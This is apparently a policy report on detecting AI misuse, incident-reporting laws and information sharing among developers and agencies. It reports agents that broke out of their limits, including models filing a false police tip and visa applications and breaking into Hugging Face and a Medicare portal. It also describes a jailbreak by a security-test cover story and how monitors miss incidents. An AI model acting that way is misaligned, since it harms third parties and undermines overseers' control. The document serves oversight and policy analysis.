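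Several things made the tip easy to miss. The harm came from where the model sent it, and the text contained nothing about hacking or weapons, so an ordinary misuse filter would have had little reason to flag it. The model's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for violations of those instructions might have found nothing wrong. The police's spam filter caught the tip, so no detective called to ask about it.

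Anthropic had already missed a more serious control incident for a different reason. In the summer of 2026 it searched the transcripts of its security tests for cases where a model had gained access to outside systems. Anthropic says the search overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained an incident from January. A classifier's published error rate doesn't account for incidents in transcripts that were never searched.

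Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute per transcript, this review would have taken about 85 people a year, so Anthropic used its own models to help. It had also used Claude extensively to investigate GTG-1002. Using models saves a great deal of labour, but a false story that misleads a model during an attack may mislead it again when it reviews the transcript, so errors at the two stages are not independent.

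Anthropic has also built a real-time classifier for its internal tests. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

After the false tip, Anthropic restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations and tested its detection tools on the cases it had found. The tools blocked every case, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is a weak test because Anthropic already knew what these cases looked like. It also doesn't measure how many harmless actions the tools would block.

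### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Reviewing more conversations intrudes on more users, most of them innocent. Anthropic's Clio tool instead produces aggregated patterns. It has a model summarise each conversation and leave out private details. Other software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and also checks for any remaining private information. Staff see descriptions such as "requests for help with security tests" and the size of each group.

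Clio is good at finding misuse that nobody thought to look for. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used nearly identical prompts to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, but the similarity of the prompts revealed the network. Clio would probably miss a lone offender like the man in the payroll case.

A developer could combine the two approaches. If Clio showed that requests for security tests had suddenly tripled, staff could run a stricter classifier on that group alone and read only the conversations it flagged. They could do this only while the developer still kept the original conversations.

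### Identity checks on users

Bans work better if the same person can't return under a new name. When Anthropic detects possible abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans anyone who doesn't. Users who don't set off an alarm can avoid the check, which spares honest users but also misses some criminals.

Other developers ask for identification before giving access to their most capable models. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued identity document. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone who wanted 5,000 verified accounts at once would need 5,000 documents.

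Identity checks can also reduce false alarms. If the 500 security testers in the earlier example verify their identities and employers, the developer can give them looser filters for hacking requests and apply stricter ones to everyone else. Reviewers can then spend less time on people whose work explains their requests. But a verified tester who turns to crime would also have the looser filters.

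A criminal can use somebody else's identity or, as in the ShinyHunters case, a stolen API key that belongs to a verified company. A well-funded group can set up its own company. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a proxy service for American models through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. When a deployer buys access, the developer's identity check may cover the deployer but not user 5512.

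Strong safeguards can also push misuse to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's staff gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model, which had strong safeguards. They switched to an older Anthropic model and another American developer's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

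## Legal duties to report incidents to authorities

A developer that has traced the payroll break-in to user 5512 and helped the coding assistant's company ban him probably doesn't have to report it to any authority. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but they cover only extreme cases, and the European Union's broader duty may not cover the break-in either. None of these laws requires a developer to warn the victim, so the 72-hour deadline for warning the shipping firm is still hypothetical.

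### The parts of a reporting rule

A reporting rule has to specify who must report, which events count, when the deadline starts to run, how long the company has to report, who receives the report, who else may read it, and what a company risks by not reporting. One weak part can undermine the others; for example, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if it doesn't start to run until the company has finished a two-month investigation.

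California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules.

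The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It leaves specific deadlines to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

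| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 (fines since August 2026) |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | The same four kinds | "Serious incidents" |
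| Clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that it happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | On having facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the code, on learning that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | As in California | As in California | No separate deadline |
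| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

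The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets no delayed start for incident reports. Its 1 January 2028 date applies only to the safety plans that large developers must publish and to the yearly audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can give the wrong impression because it lists the 72-hour incident reports in a sentence that begins with that date.

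### Who has to report, and to whom

All four duties fall on developers. Neither the coding assistant's company, which only builds on somebody else's model, nor the compute provider has to report under them. If something goes wrong while an outside laboratory is testing a model, the developer still has to report, but in California the reporting period starts only when the developer itself discovers the incident. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during such a test, which counts as a control incident. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

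In the three states, every developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue in California and at least 3% in the EU.

An incident report can be short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York asks for the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. All three states let developers correct a report later.

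The public can also report incidents, so the shipping firm could describe the break-in to California's Office of Emergency Services. However, the office is required to review only developers' reports and "may" review the others. That is unfortunate, because the victim may notice an incident long before the developer does.

Authorities depend mostly on the company's honesty, or on its employees, to learn about incidents. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, for example by hiding an incident. The protection doesn't cover a contractor who reads transcripts, or an engineer with unrelated duties who happens to see an attack.

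Illinois also requires large developers to register with the state's emergency management agency and name three people whom officials can contact, which could save time in an emergency. A developer that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### When the clock starts

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, a word SB 53 doesn't define. New York and Illinois are stricter. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a developer in New York has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

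Suppose a monitor flags an agent's strange behaviour on day 0. On day 3, an engineer finds records showing that the agent hacked into a hospital and disabled equipment, injuring a patient. The company's lawyers and engineers finish their investigation on day 25. In New York or Illinois, the report would be due on day 6. In California, the company might argue that it discovered the incident only on day 25, and so wait until day 40 to report it.

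If California cut its deadline to 48 hours but the company's argument succeeded, the report would arrive on day 27. If California instead kept 15 days but started the clock at reasonable belief, it would arrive on day 18. In this example, the trigger matters more than the deadline. (The 24-hour rule would come into play only if the agent still posed an imminent danger when the company found out.)

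Under rules of this kind, the reporting deadline doesn't start until a company notices an incident, which may give it a reason not to look very hard. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and fining them if they don't follow their own plan. A developer that promised to scan its logs every week and didn't could be punished even if it had nothing to report. But because developers write these plans themselves, they can choose to promise less.

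### What counts as an incident

California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and New York's definition is essentially the same:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
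- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", or evading the control of its developer or user.

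The wording on human oversight excludes a lot of misuse. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in. If a similar campaign caused $2 billion in damage, it might not meet the definition because its operators supervised it, although the same attack by an unsupervised agent clearly would. The legislators seem to have had weapons and runaway agents in mind, rather than criminals who use AI as a tool and supervise it.

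The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of victims and applies whether or not a person was supervising the model. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters.

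The table shows how both definitions apply to six events, assuming that each involves a model large enough to be covered and that the EU's rules apply where it happened. The first, fifth and sixth events are invented.

| Event | Type | State laws | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll break-in | Misuse | No | Doubtful |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Misuse | No, on what Anthropic has disclosed | Probably, under the code |
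| Hugging Face break-in | Control incident | Not clearly | Disputed under the Act |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Control incident | No | Probably not |
| Model helps make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people | Misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Thief copies a model's parameters, nobody is hurt | Attack on an AI system | No | Yes, under the code |

The last row is perhaps the strangest result. Someone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards and use it without any monitoring, yet the three states don't require a report until somebody has been hurt. By then the authorities have lost time they could have spent looking for the thief.

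### Why agent breakouts fall short

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout, meaning an incident in which an agent escapes its limits, has clearly met the state-law threshold for reporting. The known breakouts didn't involve stolen parameters, killed or injured nobody, and fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A breakout in which the agent deceived its developer by hiding its actions might qualify even if nobody was harmed, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer, is the first to judge whether it did.

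Criminal law doesn't fill the gap either. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors have a suspect when a person orders the attack, as in the payroll case, but when an agent acts on its own, there may be nobody whose intention they can prove.

The first dispute over what a developer must report arose under the EU's rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident.

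OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The break-in caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that such a breach wasn't a serious incident. But the code is voluntary, and a court would have to start from the Act.

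The dispute also shows that an authority can find a report inadequate. The Act requires developers to report "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures, but developers and regulators can easily disagree about how much is enough. If the AI Office explains what was missing, other developers will know better what to send.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) urge California to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also list the triage of that information among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Hardly any incidents meet the current definition, so triage is easy for now. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with company names removed,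 but so few incidents qualify that the summary could be very short.

### Cyber-incident rules that apply to everyone

Older laws on data breaches and hacking cover some of the incidents that AI laws miss. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers important sectors, including cloud computing and transport. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later.

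In the United States, companies listed on a stock exchange must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting major incidents to CISA, but Congress left CISA to write the detailed rule that puts the duty into effect.

These rules mostly apply to the organisation whose systems or data were compromised. If the payroll server held records of employees in France, the shipping firm would have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. Its report would describe a stolen password and a new administrator account, but not the AI system behind them, because the firm doesn't know about it. The developer does know but has no breach of its own to report, so the authority won't learn about the AI system unless the two companies share information.

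The stock-market rule has the same limit. Anthropic filed for a public listing in October 2026. Once listed, it would have to disclose material attacks on its own systems, but the rule would not normally cover an attack by one of its models on someone else's systems.

### The US federal demand

The federal government began demanding reports of AI incidents in October 2026, after a control incident in which an Anthropic model filed visa applications on the real State Department website. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through a public form for non-immigrant visas. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

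Anthropic told the department on 8 October, at least 130 days after the application in May. The next day it published a report on several incidents but did not name the affected systems.

The Super Intelligence Force responded the same day, 9 October. It is a White House task force set up that month and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told AI companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and it called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But Aydogan reports that its statement didn't specify penalties or means of enforcement.

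The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

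The meeting did assign Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards). It would therefore cover misuse as well as control incidents. The guide that NIST, NSA and CISA published a day later also provides channels for reporting control incidents and near misses, but using them is voluntary.

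The federal demand is broader than the state laws, but most of its details are unspecified. "Immediately" could mean as soon as a filter raises an alarm or after staff have confirmed an incident. It is equally unclear which events count. If every successful misuse counted, the hypothetical developer whose two filters correctly flag 86 harmful exchanges a day would have to send more than 31,000 reports a year, and federal officials would not read most of them.

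It is also unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand. Federal agencies generally need a law, or a rule made under one, before they can fine anyone for not reporting. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta had found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The government can apply pressure in other ways, because AI companies want federal contracts and good relations with the White House.

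### Candour and liability

Companies also have legal reasons to say as little as possible. Hoefer explains that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. People trying to prevent the next incident need those details, but prosecutors and victims could also use them in court against the company.

The state laws only partly address this problem. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a journalist can't get a copy that way, but they don't stop the attorney general from using the reports. In Illinois, the developer must send its report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue it for breaking the reporting law. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the attorney general.

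In November 2026, federal agencies received a request to limit liability for 12 months. This could make companies more willing to report early, particularly while the process is new and nobody knows how officials will use the information. But a federal agency can only hold back its own cases, and can't stop a state or a private victim from suing. That same month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

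Limiting liability also has a drawback if it protects a company from the consequences of the incident itself. Agencies could probably achieve most of the benefit by promising only not to use the contents of a promptly filed report against the company that sent it. They could still act on evidence they found elsewhere, and a company that hid an incident would get no protection.

### The Medicare portal breach

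On 18 June 2026, in another control incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent also reached three other systems, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. (UA.News puts the notice in mid-September, which would make the delay slightly longer.)

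OpenAI emailed its notice to a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor and said that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent hadn't obtained citizens' personal data. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

How the 84 days divide between detection and notification depends on when in August OpenAI discovered the breach. If that was on 1 August, detection took 44 days and notification 40. If it was on 31 August, detection took 74 days and notification 10. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month, which suggests it discovered the breach around 10 August, with 53 days for detection and 31 for notification.

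The table uses that estimate to show what the total delay would have been under different deadlines. It assumes that each deadline applied to the incident and ran from 10 August, and that OpenAI used all the time allowed.

| Deadline | Detection (days) | Notification (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 53 | 31 | 84 |
| 15 days, as in California | 53 | 15 | 68 |
| 5 days, as in the EU code for cybersecurity breaches | 53 | 5 | 58 |
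| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | 53 | 3 | 56 |
| 48 hours, as proposed for California | 53 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 hours, as for imminent danger in the three states | 53 | 1 | 54 |

California's deadline would have saved 16 days, and even the strictest deadline would have saved only 30, because none of them shortens detection.

The state deadlines probably wouldn't have helped. The breach doesn't seem to meet the laws' definitions, and two of the laws weren't in force. Even a report to California would have gone to a state office in Sacramento, not to the Australian government. SB 53 lets that office pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. So even if California had required a report within 48 hours, Australia might still have learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email.

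A company can meet a 24-hour reporting deadline by emailing an inbox that nobody checks over the weekend. A reporting rule should therefore name an office that is always staffed and treat the deadline as met only when someone there has confirmed receipt.

### Australia's response

The Australian government ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The recommendation on reporting was only to consider requiring companies to notify authorities of AI security incidents within a fixed time. Such a duty could cover models that behave improperly as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents, so it might apply to the Medicare breach without proof of injury or vast damage.

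UA.News lists prompt notification as one of six obligations under consideration. AI companies would also have to maintain safety controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent assessments of their models, publish their safety frameworks and respond to changes in standards. Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, which could give developers a designated body to notify.

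The review also suggested looking at criminal penalties. One possible offence would apply to developers who failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harmful actions that their model carried out. This would avoid the problem with the US hacking law, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anybody intended the break-in. But it could make engineers more nervous about writing down what went wrong. If Australia adopts both the offence and a duty to report, it will have to decide whether prosecutors may use the reports.

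### How short a deadline should be

In November 2026 the expert panel advising Governor Newsom recommended that California shorten its deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require reports of more kinds of incident. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting" into law.

The best reason for a short deadline is that other victims may follow the first. The agent that entered the Medicare portal also reached other systems, whose operators could have checked their logs and changed their passwords if they had known. An approximate date, the agent's network address and the weakness it had exploited would have been enough for them to start, even before an investigation was finished.

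The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines must leave time for analysis. A developer has to establish what happened before it can explain why the incident qualifies for reporting, and the people best able to write the report may be busy trying to contain the damage. A developer that reports in a hurry can also blame the wrong customer or miss some victims.

Short deadlines also lead to more false reports. Suppose a developer investigates 50 suspected incidents a year, and five are real. If the deadline is 48 hours and its staff can rule out 20 of the false alarms by then, it has to report the remaining 30 incidents, 25 of them mistakenly. If the deadline is 15 days and they can rule out 43, it reports seven, two of them mistakenly.

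For severe incidents, those extra reports seem worthwhile. If an official spends half a day on each, 30 reports take up 15 working days a year, which a state can easily staff. But there may be thousands of near misses, and most don't require anybody to act that week, so a monthly summary would work better for them. Hoefer notes that the think tank GovAI wants reporting systems to include near misses and to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

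The Forum's objection is also weaker if companies can send a warning first and the analysis later. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer sends a first report with basic facts, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. The three states' rules are compatible with this approach because they require little at first and allow amendments. But California requires companies to explain why the incident qualifies, and a company may not know that after two days. It would help to let companies report a *suspected* critical incident and withdraw the report later without penalty.

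A 48-hour deadline would make little difference on its own, because no breakout has clearly met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. California's legislators would also have to change that definition, for example to include any unauthorised access by a developer's agent to somebody else's computer system, and any theft of a model's parameters. To cover more misuse, they could lower the $1 billion limit and remove the condition that a cyberattack must lack human oversight. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident.

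## Sharing warnings between companies, researchers and agencies

After the coding assistant's company bans user 5512, he can open an account with a competitor the same evening. The competitor's product may run on another developer's model, and he can tell that model the same story about a security test. None of the reporting laws requires the first developer to warn the second.

Suppose a malicious user tries four developers in turn. Each takes five days to notice him, and he moves on as soon as one bans him. If nobody shares a warning, he has 20 days of access. If the first developer's warning reaches the others within a day and they act on it immediately, he has six. If lawyers hold the warning back for a week, he has 12, because the second developer catches him unaided on day 10 and the third catches him when the warning arrives on day 12.

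This assumes that the other developers can recognise him. He might use a new payment card and a new network address, or switch to an open-weight model on his own machine, where no developer can ban him. There is also little public evidence of people moving between developers. The closest case is Zhipu's staff, who turned to another American developer's model when Anthropic's Fable resisted them, but Anthropic didn't say that they moved because of a ban.

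### What a useful warning contains

A warning needs indicators (traces that others can search for), the method, the kinds of model affected, the sender's confidence and any limits on passing it on. A warning about the payroll break-in might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicators | Proxy address in use from 14:02 to 14:12 UTC, new administrator account called "print2" |
| Method | User claims that a firm has ordered a security test. One agent scans the server while another looks for leaked passwords |
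| Models affected | Worked on one model. Probably works on others that can run commands |
| Confidence | High that the break-in happened, because the victim confirmed it. Low that the user gave his real name |
| Handling | Security teams only. Delete the indicators after 90 days |

The indicators and the method are more useful together. Suppose 2,000 of the second developer's customers used the same proxy address that week. Blocking the address to stop one man would also cut off 1,999 innocent people. But if only one in 500 of those innocent customers also asked for a security test, reviewers would have about five accounts to check, including his, which would take less than an hour at ten minutes each.

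Indicators such as proxy addresses go out of date quickly, because an attacker can get a new address in minutes. A description of the attacker's method stays useful for longer, because the attacker has to invent another cover story that fools the model. Companies still need both, which is why Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 left out the indicators.

The sender of a warning has to state its confidence because sharing also spreads mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans a security tester and four others copy the ban, the tester loses access to five companies' models and has to appeal to four companies that have no evidence of their own. A recipient should treat a warning as a reason to examine the account, and should ban the user only for what it finds there. If the warning turns out to be wrong, the sender should send a correction.

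Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely a warning may be shared. Its labels range from red, which restricts a warning to the people who received it, to clear, which lets anyone publish it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between competing developers is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers:

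- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including suspected actors and technical indicators;
- capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. A member may use a competitor's jailbreak to test its own model, repair its filters or prepare for an incident, but not to make its product more attractive to customers.

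The story about a security test would probably fit the first category because it gets around a safeguard. It is less clear whether members could share details about the man himself, because the Forum restricts the agreement to the most serious risks distinctive to advanced AI, and a break-in at one shipping firm may be too small to qualify. Still, a warning about the story alone would help developers catch other people who use it.

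In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum had used it to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could be harmless or harmful. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web post that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April to share ways of detecting distillation, as well as information about customers who broke their terms of service. If that is accurate, companies already use the Forum to share some warnings about particular customers.

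Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out chips, so the Forum includes the largest American compute providers as well as developers. But most deployers, including the coding assistant's company, are not members, and neither are developers such as xAI and DeepSeek. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

### Channels for everyone else

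MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public website, so the scheme can take both misuse and control incidents. MITRE then considers admitting the sender's organisation to a trusted group that receives anonymised reports.

The scheme grew out of a project for which MITRE named 16 collaborators, mostly banks, security firms and other businesses that use or protect AI systems. Microsoft was the only one of the Forum's six members among them. Anonymity makes it easier for a bank to admit an embarrassing failure. But if MITRE removes the attacker's account details and network addresses along with the bank's name, recipients can learn how the attack worked but can't search for the attacker.

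The US government has planned a broader channel since July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Many American industries have an ISAC, which collects warnings from its members and distributes them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave responsibility for the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

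In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that the AI information-sharing centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By late November, there was no public sign that it had opened.

Some people in the industry doubt that AI needs a new information-sharing centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology sector's centre (IT-ISAC), argues for using the existing ones. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Frontier Model Forum's director likewise told a House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions (Meserole, 2026). Both organisations are existing channels, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are probably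 right about speed. However, most existing centres serve a single industry, while a trick that works on a popular model threatens that model's customers in every industry. A small AI team that passed developers' warnings to every centre might be enough.

Companies can already send warnings about AI to CISA. In January 2025, the agency published a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments (CISA, 2025). The playbook explains how to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which legal protections apply and what CISA does with the information. However, CISA has been absent from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts say in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

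In July 2026 the government also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. It brings together AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and companies that provide essential services, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Gold Eagle checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and sends the confirmed ones to the software's makers, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. If the man's agent had broken in through an unknown flaw in the payroll software, Gold Eagle could have helped protect every other firm that used it, but it wouldn't have told other AI developers about the man.

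### A fusion centre for classified warnings

Some of the most useful information for detecting misuse is secret, so developers can't see it. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an intercepted message that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step in making a nerve agent. A customer who asks a model about that step looks to the developer like a chemistry student. The agency knows what to look for but can't see the prompts, and it can't tell the developer without revealing classified intelligence.

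*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to connect government agencies and AI companies. Government and company staff with security clearances would work together on classified computer systems. The agencies would explain how hostile groups try to obtain weapons, so that developers could design better filters and tests. The companies would report suspicious behaviour on their services, with sensitive details removed, and analysts would look for patterns across the reports.

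Hersman wants the centre to focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies already have ways to share unclassified warnings about cyberattacks, which are common. Biological attacks are rare, so developers have few real cases to learn from, and much of what governments know about such threats is classified. Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure systems and cleared staff to exchange this information.

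The proposal followed a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak and restored access 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the confusion partly on the lack of shared facts and of an established process. A presidential memorandum that June told agencies to build partnerships for sharing threat intelligence, but she objects that it focuses on cyber threats and relies on ad hoc arrangements.

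A fusion centre would have trouble using secret intelligence without revealing it. If a cleared engineer adds a filter for questions about that one step in making the nerve agent, colleagues who review the flags can guess what the agency knows. A filter that covers ten steps would hide the secret better but flag more innocent chemists. Developers would also send information about their customers to intelligence agencies. Hersman calls for strong protection of civil liberties. One safeguard would be to share patterns of behaviour by default and require a court order for names.

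The centre would do little in the payroll case, where nothing is classified and the best evidence comes from the victim.

### Giving outsiders someone to contact

Outsiders can find it hard to deliver a warning, even to CISA. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian, found keys to CISA's internal cloud systems in a public code repository. Valadon says nine notification emails went unanswered. This was an ordinary security leak, not misuse of an AI system or a control incident.

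Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) summarises the account CISA published on 9 July. Valadon had emailed the contractor and used a CISA reporting platform intended for flaws that affect the wider community, not CISA itself. He finally involved a reporter, and CISA learned of the leak when the reporter asked about it on 15 May. CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

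A working inbox would have solved only part of the problem. CISA had no plan for responding to incidents in the cloud or on GitHub, which hosted the repository, so staff had to write one during the incident. Replacing the keys also took longer than they expected because CISA's systems were connected to those of other agencies and companies.

Six days after publishing its account, CISA joined four allied agencies in advising software suppliers on how to receive reports of flaws. The agencies recommend that suppliers publish a policy inviting reports from anyone and put contact details in a security.txt file, a standard text file on a company's website that both people and software can read. They also recommend keeping these reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them, and acknowledging each one, ideally within two or three business days.

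Three business days is reasonable for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but too slow for an attack in progress. If the shipping firm writes on a Friday evening, its warning could wait until Wednesday, while the payroll break-in took ten minutes. A developer therefore also needs an emergency contact on duty at all times. Authorities need one too, as OpenAI's email to a general Australian government inbox showed.

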